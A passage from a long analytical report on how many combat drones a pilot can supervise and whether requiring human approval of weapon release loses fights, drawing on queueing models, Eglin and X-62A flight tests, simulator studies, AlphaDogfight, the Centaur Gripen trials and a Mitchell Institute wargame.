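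Neglect time varies during a mission, too. A drone circling in an empty sky might need nothing for ten minutes, while one approaching enemy fighters might need a decision after 30 seconds. If each decision also takes 30 seconds, fan-out is two. Drones flying together would probably meet the enemy together, so they would need more attention at the same time.

### When several drones ask at once

The formula assumes that only one drone needs the operator at a time. In practice, two may need an answer at the same moment, and one has to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how long.

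Suppose each drone asks for a decision every 50 seconds on average, and the pilot takes an average of 10 seconds to answer. In the simplest model, questions arrive at random, answer times vary at random and the pilot deals with questions in order. With *n* drones, the average time from question to answer, in seconds, is

*W* = 1 / (1/10 − *n*/50)

| Drones | Share of the pilot's time spent answering | Average time to an answer |
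|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.5 seconds |
| 2 | 40% | About 17 seconds |
| 3 | 60% | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 50 seconds |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

This example, which uses invented numbers rather than measurements of any CCA, shows why a pilot can seem to cope well until one more drone arrives. Going from two drones to four doubles the number of questions but triples the wait, to 50 seconds. An aircraft at 250 meters per second flies 12.5 kilometers in that time. Each drone needs 10 seconds of attention in every 50, so the fan-out formula would allow five drones, but with five the queue keeps growing.

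The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If each drone waits for an answer before sending another request, and sends that request 50 seconds later on average, the wait with four drones is only about 16 seconds. The pilot has a shorter queue, but the drones make fewer requests and may be idle while they wait.

Answering slightly faster also helps a great deal when the pilot is busy. In the original model with four drones, cutting the average answer time from 10 seconds to eight reduces the wait from 50 seconds to about 22. Software could also put urgent questions first, although it would then determine what the pilot sees.

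### The Eglin flights

The Air Force has studied the pilot's workload in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the 40th Flight Test Squadron uses the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone made by Kratos, as a stand-in for a CCA because the two are similar in size and basic layout. Maj. Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot in the squadron, told the 2026 conference that the team had progressed in stages.

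The first flights covered basic navigation and safety. The next were one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, in which the drone used real or simulated sensors and weapons. The agents that flew these missions ranged from scripted rules to neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. On one such flight in August 2023, a trained network flew a real XQ-58A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

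In the most recent stage that McMullen described, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with XQ-58As in a two-against-two fight beyond visual range. Accounts of how many drones flew with these fighters are confusing. Hodges (2025) wrote in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, an Air Force Research Laboratory announcement, that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E "each controlled two" XQ-58As, which suggests four drones in total. Air Force Times' *Fighter pilots integrate drones into air combat training* (2025) also reports two drones per pilot, but only two drones in the whole exercise.

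The evidence better supports a total of two drones. Eglin had received its first two Valkyries by late 2022, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie solves air combat challenge problem while under AI control*, and the base was still operating two when McMullen spoke in 2026. He also said two took part in the joint flight with the F-15E and F-16. The laboratory's sentence can still be true if both crews directed the same two drones, perhaps one after the other. Eglin could have borrowed two more for the 2025 flight, but none of the accounts mentions any.

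The flights are therefore evidence that a fighter crew can direct two drones, but not that two crews have simultaneously directed two each. In the F-15E, the weapons officer who sits behind the pilot could have directed the drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Fighters Control Semi-Autonomous Drones in ‘Crucial’ Test* noted that the laboratory did not explain how either crew controlled the drones or which maneuvers they flew.

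### What Eglin learned about workload

In its announcement, the laboratory described the 2025 flight as "reducing pilot workload" but gave no figures or point of comparison. Flying the fighter while directing two drones seems unlikely to be less work than flying without them, unless the drones took over some of the pilot's jobs.

McMullen was more careful, saying the main purpose of the two-against-two event was to understand workload and situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The team's published findings are recommendations about the display, including how to show the pilot a drone's status and intent.

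Status is what the drone is doing now, and intent is what its software plans to do next. A drone that turns left might be starting an intercept, avoiding another aircraft or going home for fuel. If the display shows which, the pilot doesn't have to ask or work it out. But each extra label takes time to read, so a display that shows everything could slow the pilot down. McMullen said the hardest part of the work was connecting the agents to old hardware and data links, not creating them.

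The Eglin rule that agents must request permission before a simulated shot also adds to the pilot's queue. Two drones attacking two opponents could easily send requests within a few seconds of each other. The test team could have recorded how long each request waited and how often the pilot refused, but no such figures are public.

Flying close to the drones also takes practice. McMullen has flown several missions as safety chase, keeping watch from a nearby fighter and exchanging messages with the drone's software. He told CBS News' *AI in the military* that an XQ-58 can roll "a little bit snappier" than a human pilot would. A nearby pilot who doesn't expect a sudden roll has to check it, even though the drone may be flying well.

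### Simulator experiments

At the US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland, pilots sit in replica cockpits surrounded by domed screens. NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes F-35 pilots using touchscreen tablets to control several CCAs during simulated missions against an enemy. Defense News' *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (2026) reported that they controlled several CCAs at once.

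The NextGen Defense account includes neither scores nor the number of drones each pilot had, so the event is little help in estimating fan-out. The simulator would suit a proper comparison, because pilots could repeat the same mission with one, two, four and eight drones. The Navy also planned to add the E-2D, a carrier-based radar plane with several operators aboard, which would let researchers compare a fighter pilot with someone who doesn't have to fly.

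Academic experiments are smaller but report far more. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested whether pilots knew where their drones were. Five professional military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 flight hours, sat in a simulator of a single-seat attack helicopter. They read instructions on one screen and assigned tasks on a map, starting with one drone and working up to seven. Some instructions told them to look at a particular drone, and cameras timed how long their eyes took to find it, since a pilot who has lost track of a drone has to search for it.

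| Drones | Responses measured | Median time to find the drone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds | 0.40 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds | 0.71 seconds |

The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects, and concluded that awareness seemed to slip beyond two. The data support that conclusion only weakly. No difference between any two of these conditions was statistically significant, and pilots with four drones were almost as quick as pilots with two. Everyone started with few drones and finished with many, so the study can't separate the effect of adding drones from the effect of practice. The researchers blamed some very slow responses in the two-drone condition on too little training.

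The pilots' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Pilots who had partly lost track often looked first at the wrong drone, frequently the one they had dealt with most recently. This delayed them by only a fraction of a second in the experiment, but in combat, a pilot who confused two drones could send the wrong one into danger. The pilots' job was also probably easier than a real one because they did not have to fly during the test.

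Lyons and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory and two companies ran a simulator experiment to see what happens when one drone in a group is faulty. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots, some retired, each flew six scenarios with four simulated CCAs. They had to watch the drones for errors, report odd behavior and pick one drone to attack a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the six scenarios.

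Earlier laboratory work had suggested that one bad machine lowers people's trust in all the others, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. The fighter pilots mostly kept trusting the reliable drones. The faulty drone raised their workload, though pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. Lyons warned that this was one small study that others needed to repeat. With only 13 pilots, a modest pull-down effect could easily have gone undetected.

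With four drones, pilots in that simulator could still tell a good one from a bad one. But the experiment did not vary the number of drones, so it can't show whether the same pilots would have done better with two.

Training can also help pilots answer faster. In *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters*, researchers had 40 military aircrew fly a virtual-reality mission in which drones proposed targets for them to confirm. All took the same test twice, 24 hours apart. Between the tests, one group spent 45 minutes practicing target decisions on a computer, and that group became significantly faster and made fewer errors.

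Both groups reported a similar drop in workload, though only one had received the training, so feeling less busy was a poor sign of better performance. This is a good reason to be cautious about workload claims based on pilots' impressions, and to ask for error rates as well.

### Older studies with ground crews

The Air Force faced this question before the CCA program. In the early 2010s it was short of crews for its Predators, which are remotely piloted aircraft, and considered giving each pilot several. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, built a computer model of a Predator pilot's workload and checked it with working pilots. One or two aircraft were manageable on a quiet mission. With four, the pilot was overloaded 21 percent of the time, and unexpected events made the work unmanageable.

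NASA later ran a simulator experiment in which military drone pilots surveyed areas and avoided other traffic while controlling one, three or five aircraft resembling Reapers, the Predator's larger successor. Monk, Rorie and colleagues report in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that pilots took 12.1 seconds to respond to a traffic alert with one aircraft, 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five. Much of the difference came from cases where two aircraft had alerts at once. Pilots usually dealt first with the aircraft already on their main display and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, twice as long as when it was the only one with an alert.

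The pilots generally kept a safe distance from other traffic even with five aircraft, but became much less efficient at their survey missions. Whether they commanded five aircraft well depends on whether safety or efficiency matters more. An air force might accept cheap drones wasting time in a holding pattern, but not a pilot approving shots less carefully.

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020) describes an experiment in which ground operators found three drones manageable and more than six harder. Software that grouped the drones into teams helped, because operators could direct a team instead of each drone. All three studies are about operators at ground consoles, often with aircraft that needed far more steering than a CCA, so their numbers don't transfer to a fighter cockpit.

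### Too much trust and too little

How much time a pilot spends on each drone depends partly on trust. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) explains that trust matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Ideally, people trust a system as much as its performance in that situation deserves. A pilot who trusts a drone too much accepts wrong recommendations without checking them, while one who trusts it too little checks things that don't need checking or stops using the drone.

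Both change fan-out. In the earlier example, a drone flew unattended for 120 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of attention. If a distrustful pilot spends another 15 seconds double-checking, fan-out falls from five to three. If a trusting pilot glances at the display for 10 seconds and moves on, it rises to 13. The trusting pilot scores far higher but may be missing errors, so anyone testing fan-out has to count mistakes as well as drones.

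Scheff, Phillips and colleagues interviewed more than two dozen Navy and Marine Corps pilots for *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training* (2023). All 11 who had used early automation said it had affected their trust, because the systems were sometimes unreliable or did unexpected things without explanation. One pilot said that people often switch off equipment that gives too many false alarms.

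Pilots could regain trust with practice. Sometimes they found that the system had worked correctly and they had misunderstood it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a later case study of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot's input, also treats trust as rising and falling during use.

CCA pilots also wanted as much information and detailed control as possible at first, then asked for less as they gained confidence, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. Asking for less data could mean that pilots have learned which readings matter, or that they have become complacent. The two look the same until something goes wrong, so the best way to tell them apart is to plant faults, as Lyons and colleagues did, and count how many the pilots notice.

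Frequent software updates make this harder. The Air Force wants to improve its mission autonomy continually, and every update could change behavior that pilots have learned to expect. A pilot might trust a drone because of 50 good flights, even though 45 of them used an older version of the software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, said that practice would show how software changes affect both the drone and the pilot directing it.

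### Asking a drone why it turned

Fighter pilots build trust in one another partly through the debrief, a detailed discussion after each flight in which they replay the mission and ask why someone turned early or missed a contact. Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, wants pilots to be able to do something similar with drones, by questioning a language model about what a drone's software did and why.

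MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building such a tool for his unit, called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine). It takes in the mission plan and flight data, and pilots ask it questions as if the drone's pilot were in the room. The unit received a prototype in early July for testing. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team, said pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but a debrief may raise dozens of questions and the tool could save a lot of time.

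ARCADE grew out of a research project that began after laboratory staff talked to a Reaper unit about how debriefs improve teamwork. Andrew Heier, who leads the work, said pilots will adopt ARCADE only if they trust it. Commercial language models lack fighter pilots' jargon, and language models can produce fluent but false statements. A pilot could therefore come to trust a drone because of a convincing but wrong explanation.

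It is easier to find out what a drone did than why, especially when a neural network flew it and there is no rule to look up. The flight data may show that the drone turned four seconds after a contact appeared, which suggests that the contact caused the turn but doesn't prove it.

Engineers can check such an explanation by rerunning the same agent in a simulator with the contact removed. If the drone still turns, the contact wasn't the reason. McMullen argued at the 2026 conference that pilots need to be able to question agents after a mission to understand particular decisions. A debrief can correct a pilot's expectations before the next flight, but during a flight the pilot has only the display.

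### The ratios planned and the ratios tested

The Air Force has not published how many CCAs it expects one person to direct, and the exact figure was classified in January 2025. Since 2022 its leaders had spoken of two to five drones per fighter, most likely two. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then the service's director of force design, said testing and simulation now pointed to larger numbers.

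| Drones per fighter or person | Where the number comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Air Force's early planning figure | Plan |
| At least 3 | Australia's goal for its combat fleet | Plan |
| 6 or 7 | A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank | Recommendation |
| 8 | Lockheed Martin, for the F-35 | Company statement |
| 1 | F-22 pilots with an MQ-20 or a YFQ-44A | Flight |
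| 2, probably shared by two crews | F-16 and F-15E crews at Eglin | Flight |
| 4 | Fighter pilots in the Lyons experiment | Simulator |
| Up to 7 | Helicopter pilots in the Shillig experiment | Simulator |

*F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that an F-35 pilot has also directed an MQ-20. The Australian E-7A operator directed two real drones and a simulated one, but didn't have to fly the plane.

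Kunkel said that fairly simple software had reduced the pilot's workload enough to make larger teams practical. He may well be right, since he had seen classified test results. His argument also fits the fan-out formula, because a drone that can reliably hold a patrol with simple software can go a long time without attention. But the public doesn't know what the pilots in those tests were doing, how many drones they commanded or how many mistakes they made.

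Lockheed Martin's number is even harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones and that the company had shown this to the Air Force secretary. A pilot can send orders to eight drones with a radio and a tablet without much difficulty, but Taiclet's claim does not establish whether one pilot can keep track of eight in a fight.

Nearly two years after Kunkel spoke, Cropsey said the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming", according to Trevithick. The two generals don't necessarily disagree, because Kunkel was talking about the work of directing drones, while Cropsey was worried about the data that would reach the pilot once every sensor was connected. A pilot might easily give eight orders but be unable to judge eight sets of radar contacts.

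Commanding the planned fleet of 500 CCAs at once would take 250 fighters if each directed two drones, but 63 if each directed eight.

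## Do human-commanded teams lose to fully autonomous opponents?

Frank Kendall, who started the CCA program as secretary of the Air Force, made the best-known argument against human approval in December 2023, when he told the Reagan National Defense Forum, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The Air Force has since promised that a person will decide on every weapon a CCA releases. If Kendall was right, those aircraft will lose to opponents whose governments make no such promise.

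### What Kendall said

According to *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, the U.S. Air Force's official account of the forum, Kendall went on to say that people could supervise the AI, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose". He gave speed as the reason, calling the gap between how long a person takes and how long the AI takes "the key difference". Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) quotes him as saying "human being" instead of "human", which doesn't change the meaning.

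Kendall was talking about AI in war generally, and the official account includes no trial or figure to support him. His claim also goes further than the famous sentence, because if stepping in loses the fight, having a person on the loop is worth little too.

He still wanted people to answer for what the machines did. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," he said at the same forum, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). In July 2024 he told Breaking Defense that the Air Force would keep its policy of "meaningful human control", and that the policy did not specify how certain someone must be that a contact is a threat before firing.

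In 2023 Kendall had argued that people are too slow, but by July 2026, out of office, he was arguing that they make mistakes. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". He added that "you got to be confident of that", and that the machine should start out better than a person at their best. The two claims need separate tests, because a machine could be faster than a pilot and still choose worse targets.

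Some military writers expect a future "hyperwar" in which people make almost none of the decisions. By contrast, *Warfighting*, a US Marine Corps manual quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", because someone has to recognize what the problem is before solving it. Ash Carter, as defense secretary, was certain the public would insist on keeping people involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop*. These are reasons for people to decide, but they don't show how much the delay puts a team at a disadvantage in a fight.

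### What a 10-second approval costs

If two aircraft fly straight at each other at 270 meters per second each, the gap between them shrinks by 540 meters every second. It takes about 93 seconds to shrink from 100 to 50 kilometers. If a pilot takes 10 seconds to approve a shot, the aircraft get 5.4 kilometers closer in that time.

Whether that matters depends on when the pilot can start deciding. Suppose the wingman's missile can reach an oncoming aircraft from 50 kilometers. If the team has identified the target at 100 kilometers, the pilot can approve the shot during the 93 seconds before the wingman comes into range, and the approval costs no time at all. The delay to the shot is

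delay = *a* − (*D* − *R*) / *v*

where *a* is the time the pilot takes, *D* the distance at which the pilot knows enough to decide, *R* the missile's range and *v* the closing speed. If the result is negative, there is no delay. If the target is already within range when the pilot starts, the delay is simply *a*.

| Distance at which the pilot can start deciding | Time before the target is in range | Delay from a 10-second approval | Distance lost |
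|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 93 seconds | None | None |
| 53 km | 5.6 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 2.4 km |
| 40 km | None | 10 seconds | 5.4 km |

Stealthy aircraft are built to be detected late, so an enemy could well force a team into the situation in the bottom row. Approving early also burdens the pilot, who then has to keep watching the target and be able to withdraw the approval.

A wingman doesn't necessarily lose the fight even with the full delay. Suppose it and an autonomous enemy aircraft detect each other at 50 kilometers and carry identical missiles that average 900 meters per second. The enemy fires at once, while the wingman waits 10 seconds for approval and fires from 44.6 kilometers. Each missile closes on its target at 1,170 meters per second, so the enemy's missile arrives after 42.7 seconds and the wingman's after 48.1. The arrivals are 5.4 seconds apart, rather than 10, because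 the wingman's missile has less distance to cover.

If neither aircraft turns, both are destroyed. When the wingman is hit, its missile is about 6 kilometers from the enemy, so the missile is probably homing with its own radar. A commander might accept losing a cheap drone to destroy an expensive fighter. The enemy's advantage is that it can stop guiding its missile and turn away about five seconds earlier, which may be enough to outrun the wingman's missile.

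The delay grows when there are several targets. A pilot who approves four shots one after another, at 10 seconds each, delays the last by 40 seconds, or 21.6 kilometers. Marking the four aircraft as a group would cut the delay back to 10 seconds if the pilot can judge them all in one look. Supervising several drones also creates a queue of other requests.

### Close range

In a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighters, the pilot has no time to approve each shot. During tests in September 2023, an AI-controlled F-16 and a piloted one came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour, an Air Force test officer said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024). If that was their combined speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. At that distance, even a quarter-second delay matters, because a target crossing at 200 meters per second moves 50 meters in that time,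 more than three times the length of an F-16.

A pilot could still approve the target before the aircraft meet and leave the rest to the software. Most CCAs are not meant to dogfight. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024), in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, argue that CCAs don't need supersonic speed or very tight turns unless they are designed for close combat. Leaving those out makes the aircraft lighter and cheaper.

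Dodging a missile is similarly urgent, since one detected 10 kilometers away and closing at 1,170 meters per second arrives in 8.5 seconds. But a wingman doesn't need permission to dodge, because release authorization covers only weapons. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion maneuvers on a modified F-16, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). An aircraft like that could react to an attack at machine speed and still wait for a person's approval before shooting back.

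Kendall's claim is therefore most plausible when the enemy appears late, in numbers or at close range, and when the pilot has to approve each shot separately. Jamming also strengthens the claim, because it can block approval altogether. The claim is weakest in a long-range fight against an enemy the team has already identified.

### AlphaDogfight

The most famous contest between AI and a fighter pilot took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, and eight teams entered. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams, and its software then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", five fights to none.

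DeMay, White and colleagues built the contest and ran it entirely in a simulator at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their paper, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), describes five fights that began from neutral positions at various altitudes. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset with displays meant to give him the same information the AI had. Heron's agent won mostly with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, which he also lost.

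The strongest practice opponents that the laboratory built for the teams learned by self-play. The newest version of an agent fought older copies of itself, facing the strong ones more often. Once it won often enough, the program saved a copy and started on the next version. Self-play works well when a simulator runs much faster than real time and the rules never change, but real air combat meets neither condition.

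The contest also favored the software in other ways. Heron's agent had perfect information about the other aircraft's position and movement, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Guns were the only weapons. Banger began by following Air Force training rules, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, while the agent could ignore them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, but he was only one pilot, and five wins in a row are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55 percent at the usual confidence level. Heron's agent also lost 4 of its 20 fights against Lockheed Martin's agent in the final between companies.

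AlphaDogfight compared an unsupervised machine with a person who had to fly the aircraft and aim its gun by hand. It did not test a machine that, like a loyal wingman, flies itself and waits for a person's approval. The program's manager, Col. Dan Javorsek, wanted the software to handle the dogfighting while a pilot supervised several aircraft, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). He called the simulation a "limited environment".

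### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA then put such agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The last of them included what DARPA (2024) called the first dogfights in the air between an AI-controlled F-16 and one flown by a human.

Officials withheld the number of wins and losses from the X-62A flights, citing national security. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the DARPA program manager, said that asking who won missed the point, because the flights were meant to show that engineers could test AI agents safely. The team found differences between the simulator and real flight, and learned that it could load new software just before takeoff and switch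 between versions of an agent in the air.

Kendall later rode in the aircraft while the AI flew it against an experienced pilot. The rules set a floor at 10,000 feet, and each time the jet reached it, the AI pulled up and resumed the maneuver. Kendall told the audience in July 2026 that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least". He has decades of experience with weapons programs, but his impression from the passenger seat is weaker evidence than the scores would be, and officials withheld those.

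AlphaDogfight's agents had their opponent's exact position, but a real aircraft has to determine it from sensor data. In April 2026, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested an AI agent under that condition. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 training jet and passed the data to the agent, which flew the intercept. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) also describes a parallel series that tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

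The agents completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A company executive said the AI could do this "effectively and reliably", but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. Even if all the attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10 percent. The tests answer one of the objections to AlphaDogfight, but they did not compare the agents with a human pilot or with a pilot supervising the same software.

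### Centaur over the Baltic

The three flights that came closest to a loyal wingman's division of labor took place in Sweden in May and June 2025. On each, Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing, took control of a Saab Gripen E fighter. Centaur had also learned by self-play. The opponent was another Gripen with a human pilot.

Unlike the dogfights, these were long-range engagements, the kind CCAs are meant for. Centaur flew the aircraft and told its pilot when to fire, according to Helsing (2025). The weapons were simulated. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar aircraft gave both sides extra targeting data and the team varied the starting distance, speeds and angles of approach. In some runs the team cut off the outside data to test Centaur without it. Sprenger (2025), in *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with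 AI in charge*, writes that Centaur also avoided flight paths that could have led to a dogfight.

In the Centaur trial, the pilot decided whether to fire, which is roughly how a CCA that needed human approval for each shot would work, except that the person was sitting in the aircraft. The trial could have measured how long the pilot took to act on each cue and whether the delay lost any fights, but the companies published no scores. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with such software. He thought some pilots still had a chance, but that this would "change fast".

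His prediction is about people who fly by hand. Being right would strengthen the case for letting software fly the aircraft, but the pilot in his trial was still there to decide when to shoot. Saab was also considering a simulated fight between two AI-equipped Gripens and two crewed opponents.

| Trial | Side with the AI | Opponent | Published result | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Agent alone, in a simulator | F-16 pilot | 5–0 to the agent | Machine with human pilot |
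| X-62A, September 2023 | Agent, with two safety pilots | Piloted F-16 | Withheld | Machine with human pilot |
| Centaur, 2025 | Agent flying, pilot told when to fire | Piloted Gripen | No scores | Machine and pilot with human pilot |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Agent using a real sensor | T-38 as a target | 27 intercepts | Nothing |

None of these trials compared a supervised team with an unsupervised one. At Eglin, fighter crews directed XQ-58As in simulated long-range fights, and the drones had to request permission before shooting. The Air Force has not published who won or how the result would have changed without the requests.

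### Wargames

A wargame can cover hundreds of aircraft, which no flight test has done. The best-documented wargame about CCAs, held at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies in July 2023, simulated a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. Three "blue" teams of Air Force and industry experts each planned a different part of the American air campaign, while a "red" team playing China looked for weaknesses and planned countermeasures, according to the institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024).

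The teams could choose from ten imaginary CCA designs. For the first two days of fighting they requested 562 aircraft, 402 of them one cheap, expendable type that could be launched from bombers or the ground. No team wanted the two most expensive designs, which could fly and turn like fighters. Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024) summed up the lesson as "cheaper is better".

The players assumed that people would stay involved in attacks. One team planned to send 110 of the expendable drones ahead of the fighters, with controllers reviewing each drone's sensor data before clearing it to attack. Gunzinger and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop supervision", but the human is in the loop if the drones can't attack until a person clears them.

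At that scale, approving each shot could take a long time. The 110 drones carried two missiles each, or 220 in all. At 10 seconds per shot, one controller would need almost 37 minutes to approve them all, and ten controllers sharing the work would need nearly four minutes. The enemy closes from 100 to 50 kilometers in 93 seconds, so the plan would need many controllers, quicker decisions or approval of several shots at once. The report on the wargame doesn't work through this problem.

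The players argued about autonomy. Members of the first team compared letting a drone hunt by itself to firing a missile with an extra booster. Another team warned that keeping a person constantly involved could limit the drones when the enemy jammed long-distance links. Some players replied that most drones would need links of only about 50 miles, which are harder to jam, as long as one or two drones in each group carried a longer-range radio.

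They also disagreed about the price of autonomy. One view was that it would be quick and cheap to add, since it requires only software, memory and processing power. But Gunzinger and colleagues warn that drones able to fight as a main force would probably need costlier autonomy than loyal wingmen do. The disagreement matters because cheap autonomy would remove one practical obstacle to letting the drones fire without approval.

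The main finding was that large numbers of cheap drones could disrupt China's air defenses before crewed fighters arrived. Some would act as decoys so that the defenders wasted missiles on them. Although the institute doesn't make the connection, this also bears on Kendall's claim, because an opponent that fires as soon as it detects something is easier to trick than one that takes 10 seconds to look. If four of six contacts are decoys and the opponent fires one missile at each contact, it wastes two-thirds of the missiles it fires.

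The wargame can't show whether requiring human approval makes a team more likely to lose, because no team played the same mission with and without it. The results were the judgments of experts planning around a table, with no published count of losses on each side. The experts also had reasons to favor the aircraft. The Mitchell Institute is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, which campaigns for a strong Air Force, and many of the players worked for defense companies. Executives from Kratos and General Atomics, which both make such drones, spoke when the institute launched the report in February 2024. The institute says it does not promote particular companies or products. Its briefing recommends more money for the Air Force and doesn't name a sponsor for the wargame.

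Brig. Gen. David Epperson said at a February 2026 conference that the Air Force was using its own wargames to work out how many CCAs to pair with crewed aircraft, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The Air Force has not published results that compare different levels of human approval.

### China, Russia and Turkey

Kendall's argument applies only if the opponent fires without human approval. Very little public evidence shows whether China, Russia or Turkey would let aircraft comparable to a CCA do this.

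China displayed several large combat drones on trucks at its September 2025 parade, but the display didn't show who authorizes their weapons. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China limited its description of unacceptable weapons to those that nobody could stop once they had started. A wingman with a pilot on the loop would fall outside that description, so the paper leaves China free to build one.

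American views of what China would do differ. Kendall told Breaking Defense that adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all" and would relax their limits further as the fighting got harder. This was a forecast, and he gave no example of a Chinese aircraft that fires by itself. One of Mitchell's blue teams assumed that Chinese commanders would control their forces rigidly and allow little initiative. Such commanders might distrust software that picks its own targets, or might prefer it to pilots because it follows its instructions.

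The most specific claim about Russia is a Ukrainian report that the V2U attack drone can select targets by itself. The V2U is a small drone that attacks ground targets, so the report is weak evidence about air combat. Russia's closest equivalent to a CCA is the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy jet drone meant to fly with the Su-57 fighter. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators had lost control of it. The incident suggests that the aircraft relied on a link to people, at least on that flight, but it doesn't show who would have authorized its weapons.

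Rogoway notes that, in public testing, Turkey's Kizilelma shot down a target with a radar-guided missile before either American CCA had fired one. The hit is good evidence that the aircraft and missile work together, but it doesn't show whether a person approved the shot or whether the aircraft could have fired without approval.

Better photographs or more test flights might not show whether an enemy's aircraft will always wait for human approval. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book on autonomous weapons, Kendall (2026) describes the human decision as a switch, most likely a digital one. A government could secretly let the software close that switch by itself, and inspectors would need extremely detailed access to the design to find out. Kendall uses this to argue against a ban, and proposes holding designers, testers, commanders and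 political leaders responsible instead. An air force also can't safely assume that an enemy's aircraft will wait for approval just because it did so in a test.

### The missing experiment

No public trial has changed only the human's role while keeping the aircraft, weapons and opponent the same. Such a trial could start in a simulator like the Navy's in Maryland. A fighter pilot and two wingmen would repeatedly face the same fully autonomous opponents under four arrangements. In the first three, a human would approve each shot, each target, or an area in which the wingmen could fire. In the fourth, software would approve every shot after a 10-second delay.

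Comparing pilots with software that waits and then automatically approves each shot would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the pilots' judgment. If both lose equally often but the pilots hit fewer wrong targets, then the delay causes the losses and the pilots' judgment prevents mistakes. If the pilots hit just as many wrong targets, their judgment makes no difference to either result.

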